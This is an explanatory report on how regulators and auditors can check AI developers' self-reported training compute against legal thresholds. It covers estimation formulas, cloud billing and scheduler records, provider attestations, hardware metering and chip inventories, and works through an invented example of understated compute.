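# Verifying self-reported training compute

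## What a training compute claim says and why it needs checking

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, at about 3.8e25 FLOP, which means 3.8 × 10^25. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the opinions in it are their own.

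A compute claim is a developer's statement of a model's training compute, together with the records it offers in support. Few developers publish this figure, although Erben and colleagues think any major developer can produce it easily, because computing time is expensive and companies keep careful accounts of it. In the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, a developer takes on extra safety and reporting duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold. The developer that reports the figure also bears these duties if the figure is high, which gives a verifier (a regulator, an auditor or an inspector) a reason to check it.

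### Two ways of reaching a figure

The operations run on accelerators, chips built for AI work such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Each chip has a peak rate, the most operations per second (FLOP/s) it could perform in theory. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, the peak is close to 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short because parts of the chip sit idle while data moves through memory or an earlier step finishes. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate used for operations that training mathematically requires. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

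One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about four. Together that makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

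The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula with total parameters instead of active ones, but only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a fuller calculation gave 4.06e25 FLOP, compared with 3.8e25 from the short formula.

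The other method starts from the hardware. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it was busy. Multiplying by 3,600 turns hours into seconds:

training compute = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of AI models. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the same two methods. The European Commission lets developers choose either.

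### An invented claim

A made-up case helps to show the sizes involved. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, and that the job took 5.83 million accelerator-hours on chips with a peak rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Both formulas give the same answer:

6 × 1e11 × 1.4e13 = 8.4e24 FLOP

5.83e6 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.40 ≈ 8.4e24 FLOP

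Suppose also that the claim is false because the developer left out 2.5 million accelerator-hours of training, which come to 3.6e24 FLOP at the same peak rate and utilisation. The true total is then 8.33 million accelerator-hours, or 1.2e25 FLOP. In this hypothetical example claim, the true total is above the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP and the reported total is below it.

### What agreement between the two methods proves

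If the two formulas give similar answers, the claim is at least internally consistent. It contains no misplaced decimal point, and the stated chips could have done the stated work in the stated time. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can investigate large gaps between them.

The trouble is that both sets of inputs come from the same company and describe the same declared work. If the missing 2.5 million accelerator-hours went into ordinary training of the same model, they correspond to about 6 trillion tokens. A developer who drops the tokens and the hours together lowers both results by the same amount. If it drops only the tokens, the two methods disagree, but not by much:

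| What the developer leaves out | Result from parameters and tokens | Result from hours at 40% utilisation | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2e25 | 1.2e25 | Agreement, and the truth |
| 6 trillion tokens | 8.4e24 | 1.2e25 | A gap of 1.43 times |
| 6 trillion tokens and 2.5 million hours | 8.4e24 | 8.4e24 | Agreement on a false figure |

A gap of 1.43 times would not look suspicious. When Erben and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate for 23 models in Epoch AI's database, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as implausible. The developer in the middle row could also close the gap by reporting a utilisation of 28% instead of 40%, which is still within the normal range. Without a measured utilisation, the 5.83 million declared hours are compatible with anything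 from 4.2e24 FLOP (at 20%) to 1.26e25 FLOP (at 60%), so the hours alone cannot show which side of the European threshold the model falls on.

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". The regulator can only compare the developer's disclosures with each other, and direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Checking for omitted work therefore requires at least one quantity that the developer did not supply, or could not easily alter.

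### Why honest figures can differ by almost half

Accelerators often execute more operations than the model mathematically requires, mainly because memory is limited. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chip calculate them again when the backward pass reaches them, a technique called recomputation.

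Full recomputation of the activations repeats the whole forward pass. This adds two operations per parameter per token to the original six, so the chips execute a third more operations than the formula counts. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula already leaves out 6% or 7%, and the two effects together would put the executed operations about 42% above its result. This figure is calculated, not measured on a real run, and the gap would be smaller for developers who recompute only some of the activations. Two honest people can therefore report very different totals if one counts the operations the chips executed and the other uses the short formula to estimate what the model needed.

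The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out recomputation. However, their hardware formula uses average "GPU utilisation", which a developer could read as the rate at which the chips executed operations of any kind. In the example claim, the choice of reading determines whether the total exceeds the legal threshold. With full recomputation, chips that deliver 40% of their peak in required operations are executing at about 53%. A developer who put 53% into the formula would get 1.12e25 FLOP from the declared hours alone, which is above the threshold, even if it had trained no more than it said.

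A developer can also use recomputation as an excuse for a high operation count. Suppose a verifier could read a perfect counter on every chip, and the total was 1.2e25 executed operations. The developer could say that the model required 8.4e24 by the short formula and that recomputation and long texts added about 42%, which brings the total to 1.2e25. The verifier could not refute this from the total alone and would have to check the training code and its settings, which show whether the software recomputed activations and how many.

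### The thresholds and the 30% margin

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer may contest the classification, and the Commission may apply it to a model trained with less compute. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models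 stayed on schedule.

The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's law covers models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed its final amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The example claim is far below these thresholds whether it is true or false, but a developer with ten times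 the hours and the same proportion missing would face the same temptation at 1e26.

Nobody can state training compute exactly, so the Commission lets developers estimate it by any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts or developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation of the law they set out.

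Under the quoted rule, the 30% margin is a percentage of the reported estimate, not of the true value. The reported figure of 8.4e24 FLOP is exactly 30% below the true 1.2e25, so someone who remembers the rule loosely as "within 30%" might conclude that the example claim just passes. But 30% of 8.4e24 is 2.52e24, so the margin reaches up to about 1.09e25. The true value is outside that margin, at 43% above the reported figure.

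The margin would not excuse this developer in any case. The Commission allows it because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for instance before training has finished. A developer who knows of 2.5 million further hours cannot offer 8.4e24 as its best judgement. A developer who reports 8.4e24 in good faith is a harder case, because the model's true figure may be as high as 1.09e25, which is above the threshold. The true figure could also exceed the threshold for any other estimate from about 7.7e24 upwards.

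Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little, even one that turns a 2e25 run into a 4e25 run, because compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is right for a model at 2e25, which is over the 1e25 threshold on either figure. The argument is less convincing for a model near 1e25, where a modest understatement removes the presumption and the duties that come with it.

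### Whether the number is worth checking

Some critics doubt that training compute deserves this attention. In 2024 Hooker argued that the link between compute and capability is becoming unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the correlation has weakened partly because developers now gain capability by letting models compute for longer when answering, and partly because they train on data generated by other models. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when explaining a lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

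Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute is a tolerable first filter and that the alternatives have worse faults. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas benchmark tests need a finished model, and a developer can train a model to underperform on them. Thresholds based on cost would need adjusting as chips get cheaper, and there is no agreement on which costs to include. Erben and colleagues would use a compute threshold only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they rely on the Commission's power to designate capable models that fall below it.

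That is a fair defence of the filter, but to designate a model, the regulator must still learn about its capabilities in some other way. Even an accurate compute figure will not always help. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a "parent" model, and the Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its accurately reported compute. Checking a compute claim establishes whether certain legal duties apply, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is.

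### Declared amounts, undeclared runs and the four parts of a claim

Erben and colleagues, in the sixth chapter of their study, divide verification into checking the amount of compute a developer has declared and establishing that no training run has gone undeclared. To check a declared amount, they suggest comparing estimates, as above, and asking the compute provider, the company that owns and operates the accelerators, how much work the developer ran. To detect undeclared runs, they suggest other measures, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers and keeping a map of large computing clusters. A few methods, including protecting whistleblowers and estimating compute from a model's measured performance, could serve both purposes.

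The example claim falls on both sides of this division. The developer declared the model and most of the work behind it, so the verifier has a declared amount to check. But the declaration omits 2.5 million hours, and a verifier who examines only the declared run, however closely, will find nothing wrong. To catch the understatement, the verifier has to search for undeclared work, as if looking for a hidden model, and then connect that work to the declared model.

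It helps to break the claim into the separate things that must be true of it.

The run must have happened as described. A developer could present authentic records of a smaller run as the history of the released model. In the example claim, the declared run did take place.

The reported hours must be complete. The example claim fails this requirement because it reports only 5.83 million of 8.33 million accelerator-hours. Proving completeness is harder than proving that a listed hour is real, because the verifier needs an independent total of chips, electricity or billed time from which to subtract everything the developer declared.

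The conversion from hours to FLOP must be accurate, and it depends on utilisation, recomputation and number format. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the formula must use the peak rate for the format the chips used. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit peak, and left the utilisation percentage unchanged, would report half the correct figure. The example claim has no such error.

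Finally, the count must include all the work that belongs to this model and only that work. Under the guidelines, a developer should count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generated 100 samples and kept the best 10 should count all 100. It need not count safety evaluations or experiments that only informed its researchers. Erben and colleagues would also leave out the generation of any synthetic data that could train other models.

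These rules can change the total greatly. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 1e11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. By contrast, Erben and colleagues calculated that one round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model that learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took around 5e20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

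In the example claim, the omitted hours were spent training the released model, so they count toward its training compute. If the chips had spent those 2.5 million hours on experiments the developer abandoned, the reported 8.4e24 FLOP would have been correct. A bill for accelerator time could look the same in both cases.

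## Cloud billing records, scheduler logs and provider attestations

A bill for accelerator time comes from the compute provider rather than the developer, though it shows little about what the chips were doing. To charge for rented accelerators, the provider must track how many it supplied and for how long. If the developer in the example claim rented its chips by the hour, the provider billed it for 8.33 million accelerator-hours, while the developer reported 5.83 million. A verifier who obtained the bill would see the difference at once. Many contracts don't allow such a direct comparison, and some developers own their chips and receive no bill.

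### One training job and the records it leaves

If the developer used 10,000 rented accelerators, the declared hours would come to about 24 days of training and the omitted hours to another 10.

The earliest record is the capacity contract, signed before training, which sets the type and number of accelerators, the period and the price. The contract limits how much compute the developer could have used, but it can't be used to tell a true account of the model's training from a false one. For example, 10,000 chips for 60 days provide 14.4 million accelerator-hours, which could be enough for either account and a good deal of other work.

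The provider's metering system records when the provider assigns each node (a server, typically with eight accelerators) to a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers bill on-demand nodes in units from a second to an hour, and reserved nodes in units from a day to several months. An on-demand invoice adds up the metered time, so it is evidence of hours allocated. A customer with reserved nodes typically owes the same amount whether it trains one model, trains five or leaves the machines idle, so the invoice only repeats the contract. Confirming that invoice would not show whether 5.83 or 8.33 million hours went into the model.

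The scheduler log is the first record that connects hours to particular jobs. Developers who rent machines often run the scheduler themselves, in which case the log belongs to them. The last record is telemetry, the stream of readings from the chips and servers, which shows whether the accelerators were in use and roughly how heavily.

| Record | Usual keeper | Main fields | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
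| Capacity contract | Provider and developer | Chip type and number, period, price | The most hours available under that contract |
| Usage metering | Provider | Customer account, node type, start and end of each assignment | Hours allocated to the customer |
| Invoice | Provider and developer | Billing period, quantity, amount due | Hours allocated, if the price depends on use |
| Scheduler log | Whoever runs the cluster, often the developer | Job times, final status, resources requested | Hours allocated to each job |
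| Accelerator telemetry | Provider, developer or both | Chip activity, memory use, power, network traffic | Whether the chips were busy |

These records have no standard retention period. According to Heim and colleagues, providers keep them for as long as regulations or their own business require. Invoices are the most likely to survive because companies are legally required to keep financial records. Telemetry is less likely to survive because of its volume. At one reading every 15 seconds, 10,000 accelerators produce 57.6 million readings a day for each quantity measured, which gives an operator a good reason to delete old data or keep only averages. A law that relied on telemetry would have to specify how long companies must store it.

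### Reading a scheduler entry

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) includes public job records from two clusters at Acme, a data centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of the clusters ran Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The log's fields include those below, shown with invented entries on the right.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submission time | 3 March, 08:50 |
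| Start time | 3 March, 09:00 |
| End time | 10 March, 09:00 |
| Final status | Cancelled |
| Requested resources | 10,000 GPUs, with processors and memory |
| Work directory | /projects/model-a/pretrain |

Multiplying 10,000 GPUs by 168 hours gives 1.68 million accelerator-hours. The entry does not include the number of operations or tokens, or identify the released model. The directory name is the closest thing to a record of the job's purpose, but the developer chose it. The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs into pretraining, evaluation and other types partly by job name, which was reasonable for a study of their own cluster but would be risky in an inspection.

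A single training run also leaves many entries. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two clusters at Meta that limit jobs to seven days. The scheduler may interrupt a job after two hours to make room for another, and if a hardware check stops a job, the system restarts it under the same job number. With a seven-day limit, the declared work in the example claim would fill at least four entries and the omitted work at least two. The developer could therefore hide all the omitted work by deleting as few as two rows from a spreadsheet before handing it over.

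Real runs leave more rows than this minimum. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied pretraining on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs between August and December 2025 and analysed 12 chains of automatic restarts, which contained 73 attempts. A verifier should ask for the cluster's complete log for the period, rather than selected rows for one model, and should count every attempt under each job number.

### How hours divide in real clusters

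A verifier with a complete log still has to decide which hours belong to the model. Published studies of clusters give some idea of how hours are normally divided.

The Acme records run from March to August 2023 and cover 4,704 Nvidia A100 GPUs in two clusters, Seren and Kalos. In Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs but 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation, which tests models on benchmarks, made up 92.9% of the jobs and 0.8% of the GPU time. In Seren, which the laboratory also used for fine-tuning and models that handle images, pretraining took 69.5% of the GPU time.

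In the example claim, the omitted hours are 30% of the true total. If the developer said those hours went to work other than pretraining, that would be unusual on a cluster like Kalos, where such work took 6% of the time, but plausible on one like Seren, where it took 30.5%. Job size is a better test than the overall split. Evaluation jobs at Acme typically used fewer than four GPUs and pretraining jobs often more than 100, so a ten-day job on 10,000 accelerators labelled "evaluation" would stand out on either cluster.

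The final status of a job is a much worse guide. About 40% of jobs at Acme failed, and the jobs that ran to completion used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a more recent study of a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models, found that cancelled jobs took 73.5% of GPU time. Failed jobs were 16.9% of all jobs but took 0.3% of GPU time. The study attributes the cancellations to the difficulty of knowing in advance how many training steps a model needs. People presumably start a long run and stop it when they are satisfied or want to change something.

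A developer who counted only "completed" jobs would therefore leave out most of its training, and it could present the rule as ordinary bookkeeping. A cancelled or failed job usually leaves a checkpoint, from which the next job continues. The GPU-hours before the checkpoint count towards the model's training compute. Work done after the checkpoint is lost and has to be repeated, so the developer could arguably leave out the lost work. The amounts at Acme were large, with the 54 jobs that stopped because of faults in NVLink, the connection between neighbouring GPUs, having run for an average of about 9,800 GPU-hours each.

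Meta's data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100-hours on clusters with about 24,000 GPUs between them. The clusters were 83% and 85% full on average. Jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the jobs and used 12% of the resources. Resource use was much less concentrated than at Kalos because Meta's researchers used the machines for many kinds of work. The 2.5 million omitted hours would be 1.7% of a total that size, and a verifier who knew only how full the cluster was could not tell that one model's account had left them out.

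Developers also differ in which compute they count, even when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours behind a released model by stage, about 53,000 in all. It states that the list excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. For one stage, however, it gives allocated cluster time, which includes startup and recovery. It also leaves out "translation inference". If that means running a model to translate text for training, it would count under the European Commission's guidelines unless the resulting data were publicly accessible. The table discloses more than most, but a verifier would still have to ask for the excluded hours before comparing it with a bill.

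### From allocated hours to FLOP

Some allocated hours contain no training. Accelerators sit idle while software loads, and again after each failure. *BootSeer* (2025) studied these startup delays over one week on a large company's cluster, where users submitted more than 28,000 jobs. Evaluation can also waste allocated time. One coding test at Acme spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19.0% checking answers while the GPU was idle.

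Kokolis and colleagues report that a training job loses time after its scheduled start by repeating work since the last checkpoint, restarting, and saving new checkpoints. They add that Meta had no reliable way of tracking these losses at scale. If the cluster's operator cannot separate productive hours from lost ones, an outside verifier with the same logs probably cannot either.

The best-known telemetry figure, which monitoring software reports as "GPU utilization", is easy to misread. It is the percentage of time during which the chip was running anything at all, not the utilisation used to calculate training compute. The median was 97% in Seren and 99% in Kalos, and *SAKURAONE* found a median of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, which mostly continued the pretraining of existing models. Putting 98.4% into the hardware formula would turn the declared 5.83 million hours into 2.1e25 FLOP,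 two and a half times the developer's figure.

The Shanghai researchers also looked at a finer measure, the activity of the "streaming multiprocessors" that do the chip's arithmetic. Its median was about 40%, which is closer to typical training utilisation. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because a multiprocessor counts as active even while it waits for data.

A verifier without a reliable measurement has to assume a utilisation:

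| Assumed utilisation | Declared hours (5.83 million) | All hours (8.33 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.3e24 FLOP | 9.0e24 FLOP |
| 40% | 8.4e24 FLOP | 1.2e25 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.05e25 FLOP | 1.5e25 FLOP |

At 30% utilisation, even the complete 8.33 million hours stay below the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP, while at 50% the declared hours alone exceed it. If a provider confirmed the complete hours, that would prove the model was over the threshold only if utilisation was above about 33%.

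It is therefore better to compare the two totals in hours before converting them to compute. The provider's total is 43% higher than the developer's whatever utilisation is assumed, and the developer has to explain the gap. Utilisation matters afterwards, when the verifier checks whether the missing hours would have changed the developer's legal duties.

The peak rate needs the same care. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 1e26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, that run would deliver about 1.6e26 operations. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip or a lower peak. A provider's statement should give the hours, the chip model and the number format separately, so that readers can calculate the total themselves.

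### The case for making providers record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Self-reporting may become less reliable as developers gain more from hiding what they do, and regulators have few ways to check the reports themselves. Providers already collect much of the relevant information for billing and maintenance. Only a few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so the burden would fall on a small group.

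"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for compute providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the least demanding, because the provider mostly has the data already and only needs to store it and release it on request. It keeps the more detailed records confidential unless an investigation needs them. To verify a report, the provider compares what it observed with the developer's declaration of how it used its compute allocation, for example to train several small models rather than one large one. If the two conflict, the provider can pass the case to the regulator.

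The provider cannot see the model, but this procedure would still require the developer in the example claim to assign the extra 2.5 million hours to some other activity. That would turn an omission into a specific false statement, which an inspector could test against job logs, code and staff interviews.

How far the provider can check such a statement depends on the kind of data. Heim and colleagues think customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data, such as the hardware requested and the hours used. Customers could disguise a job's power use, network traffic and chip activity, though this would probably slow the job down. The provider normally cannot see the code, training data or settings. *Moneo* (2022), a paper on cloud monitoring by Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, likewise notes that a cloud provider cannot interfere with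 its tenants' workloads or touch their data.

Two methods of estimating compute follow from this. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies allocated time by peak rate and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues consider it useful mainly as an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done. An "empirical" estimate uses readings from the hardware, such as instruction counts, memory traffic or power. It is more precise but is also an upper bound, because some of the measured operations may have been unrelated to the model.

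Interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 suggest that firms already collect many of these readings. But no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so a regulator would have to examine the metering system before relying on a certificate based on it.

### What a provider can and cannot detect

A provider can also try to work out what kind of job a customer is running. Researchers have trained classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 accelerator jobs to recognise ten types of AI model, with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves in controlled conditions, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

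The weakness is more serious when the customer is trying to avoid detection. A June 2025 RAND report used game theory to examine this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, draws on that report. One signal RAND proposes is the proportion of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the multiplications and additions that dominate AI work. RAND also concludes that checks on customers' identity depend less on compute thresholds than on access to specialised measurements that reveal who the user is and what they intend. A provider that has only chip-hours and an account name lacks those measurements.

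Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. Accuracy also drops when a developer spreads training over several providers, although *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* argues that providers could probably catch workloads split to avoid regulation.

For the example claim, classification can help test only some explanations for the missing hours. If the developer says it spent them answering customers' queries, chip activity and network traffic could contradict it, because training and deployment leave different patterns. If it says it spent them on a training experiment it later abandoned, the pattern would fit even if the hours had gone into the released model, because the multiply-accumulate signal would be equally high in both cases. Telling the two apart takes evidence about checkpoints and code.

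Heim and colleagues based their scheme on a United States executive order that required cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari, writing in April 2026, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

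### When the provider has a stake in the developer

Hourly billing discourages misreporting of the hours used, because a provider loses money if it understates them and a customer will complain if it sees them overstated. A flat price removes this protection, since neither side gains or loses from an accurate count of jobs.

Financial ties between providers and developers further weaken a provider's attestation. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples of close links between developers and cloud providers. A provider that owns part of a developer, or depends on it for a large share of revenue, may profit from a model's quick release and lose money if a regulator delays it. The provider could help the developer without forging anything, by certifying the contracted capacity and declining to look at the jobs, or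 by accepting the developer's own labels for them.

When the developer is also the compute provider, there may be no invoice. Meta, for instance, mainly supplies computing power to itself. Its research clusters give each project a quota of GPUs, so internal records show what each project was entitled to use, but the company that trains the models also writes those records and can change them. Heim and colleagues argue that the same duties should apply to internal provision, so that developers cannot avoid them by claiming not to be customers. That closes a legal loophole, but no outside party would be confirming the records. A verifier would still need a total from another source, such as a count of the firm's chips or its electricity bills, or the right to copy the logs directly from the machines that produce them.

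In some projects, more than one organisation could confirm what happened. *From Detection to Recovery* describes an operation shared by five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage company VAST Data. A false account of that training would have to be consistent with whatever records each of them had kept. Auditors use the same principle when they ask a company's bank to confirm its balance.

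### Who signs the statement

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. Its value as evidence of training compute depends mostly on whether the signer could know how much was used and would gain by misstating it.

| Signer | What the signature adds | Effect on the example claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Legal responsibility for a false statement | None until other evidence contradicts it |
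| A provider that is part of the developer's firm or financially tied to it | A second set of records, under the same or a friendly owner | Could expose the gap if inspectors can test the records at source |
| An independent provider | Hours and hardware from a party with no stake in the model | Exposes the 2.5 million hours if billing follows use |
| The accelerator | A measurement that neither company can easily alter | Could expose the extra operations on every chip covered |

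The developer's signature is the weakest, but it has some use because it identifies a person or company that a court can punish. An independent provider's signature is the best evidence available today, and Ansari rates the use of cloud billing records as "currently deployable".

A signature from the chip would be the strongest evidence in principle. Nvidia's H100, like recent server processors from AMD and Intel, has a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the chip can certify the integrity of code and data without revealing them. The H100 can sign proof that it is a genuine device in an approved state, but it does not issue a signed total of the operations it has performed for a customer.

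The H100's performance counters provide the necessary raw numbers on floating-point operations, instructions, memory access, power and traffic between chips. Engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware interface can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for a compute meter and the weakest against a dishonest owner. They could be useful where an independent provider controls the machines, but they add little where the developer does.

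Signed compute meters are still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how parts such as secure meters and counters could produce reports of compute use that an outsider could verify without seeing the model. The paper, which came out of an August 2024 workshop, treats resistance to physical tampering and the protection of trade secrets as open research questions. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. That processor is easier to protect, but the design's security depends on it alone, and nobody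 has published how much it would slow computation.

Ansari places on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry them. In the meantime, a developer could run undeclared training on older accelerators without a meter. Even a perfect meter would record the 2.5 million omitted hours but not which model they were used to train.

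## Counting accelerators and reconciling them with claimed use

A developer that runs its own data centres controls its own logs, but it cannot use more accelerator-hours than its chips provide. A verifier who knows how many accelerators the developer had, and for how long, can calculate that maximum. If the developer in the example claim has 50,000 accelerators, they provide 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. The 2.5 million omitted hours are 2.3% of that total.

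About 1,160 accelerators running continuously for the quarter would also provide 2.5 million accelerator-hours. A verifier whose count could be off by that many chips cannot tell from the count alone whether any hours are missing.

### The paper trail

A company's asset register lists the equipment it owns, usually with the purchase date, cost and location. Finance departments keep it largely to calculate depreciation, the gradual write-down of an asset's value. It can therefore be a poor guide to what is running. One line may cover an entire order of servers. Chips written down to zero may drop off the depreciation schedule while engineers still use them, and chips rented for a short time may never appear on it. Purchase invoices give quantities and dates, but a server can sit in a warehouse for months before anyone installs it.

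Suppliers' sales records are better evidence than a developer's own records because the developer does not write them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would collect several years of these records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects a census built on makers' records to reach very high coverage, because fairly few multinational companies hold most of the chips. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

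Chips are harder to track after their first sale. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could check that exported chips stay where it allows them. Avellar and Grunewald would trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving site's intake records. They rate this method as having low effectiveness on its own because companies can forge documents.

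### Counting a sample

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry of each AI chip's owner and location. Inspectors would visit declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips listed there, rather than checking every serial number. If 1,160 of 50,000 listed chips were missing, a sample of 128 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

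Checking a sample of chips from the register can reveal chips that are listed but missing. But a developer that wants to understate its compute has reason to leave chips off the register, and this test can't find those. The inspector also has to choose machines on the floor and look up their serial numbers in the register, as auditors do when they count stock. Even then, the inspector will miss unlisted chips in any building they never enter.

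Some mismatch is normal because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the example developer would replace about 56 chips a quarter. Chips in a heavily used training fleet may wear out faster, but staff would have to replace them at about 20 times that rate to explain a discrepancy of 1,160.

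### Chips that were not where the records placed them

The best-documented failures of chip records involve export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers a reason to keep the paperwork in order while they divert the chips.

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the chips in what appears to be the same case were worth billions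 of dollars. If the allegations are true, an inspector who only read labels would have confirmed the register. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a first screen, then verifying the identity of a sample of powered-on chips with a cryptographic signature from each.

More often, smugglers start with a legal import. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically relabels the chips, ships them on to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Malaysia's trade minister acknowledged that some companies had rented data centre space to import GPUs legally, then sent them abroad. The import papers and lease in such cases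 are genuine but out of date within weeks.

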